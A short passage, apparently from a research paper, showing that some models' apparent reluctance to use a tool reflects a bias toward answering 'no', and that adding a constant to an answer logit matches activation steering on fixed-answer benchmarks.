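The researchers tested sixteen models with reversed questions, for instance asking whether using the tool was a mistake, so that "no" meant acting. In four of the models, the apparent reluctance to act came almost entirely from a preference for answering "no".

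The researchers also tried a much cruder intervention than steering on benchmarks with a fixed answer word. They added a constant to that word's logit, choosing its size from fifty labelled examples as they had for the steering strength, and this matched steering in 19 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark. Adding a constant changes the answer margin with a slope of exactly 1 on every question, so the smallest constant that flips an answer equals its unsteered margin. A researcher could measure a precise threshold for every question this way without learning anything about a representation.
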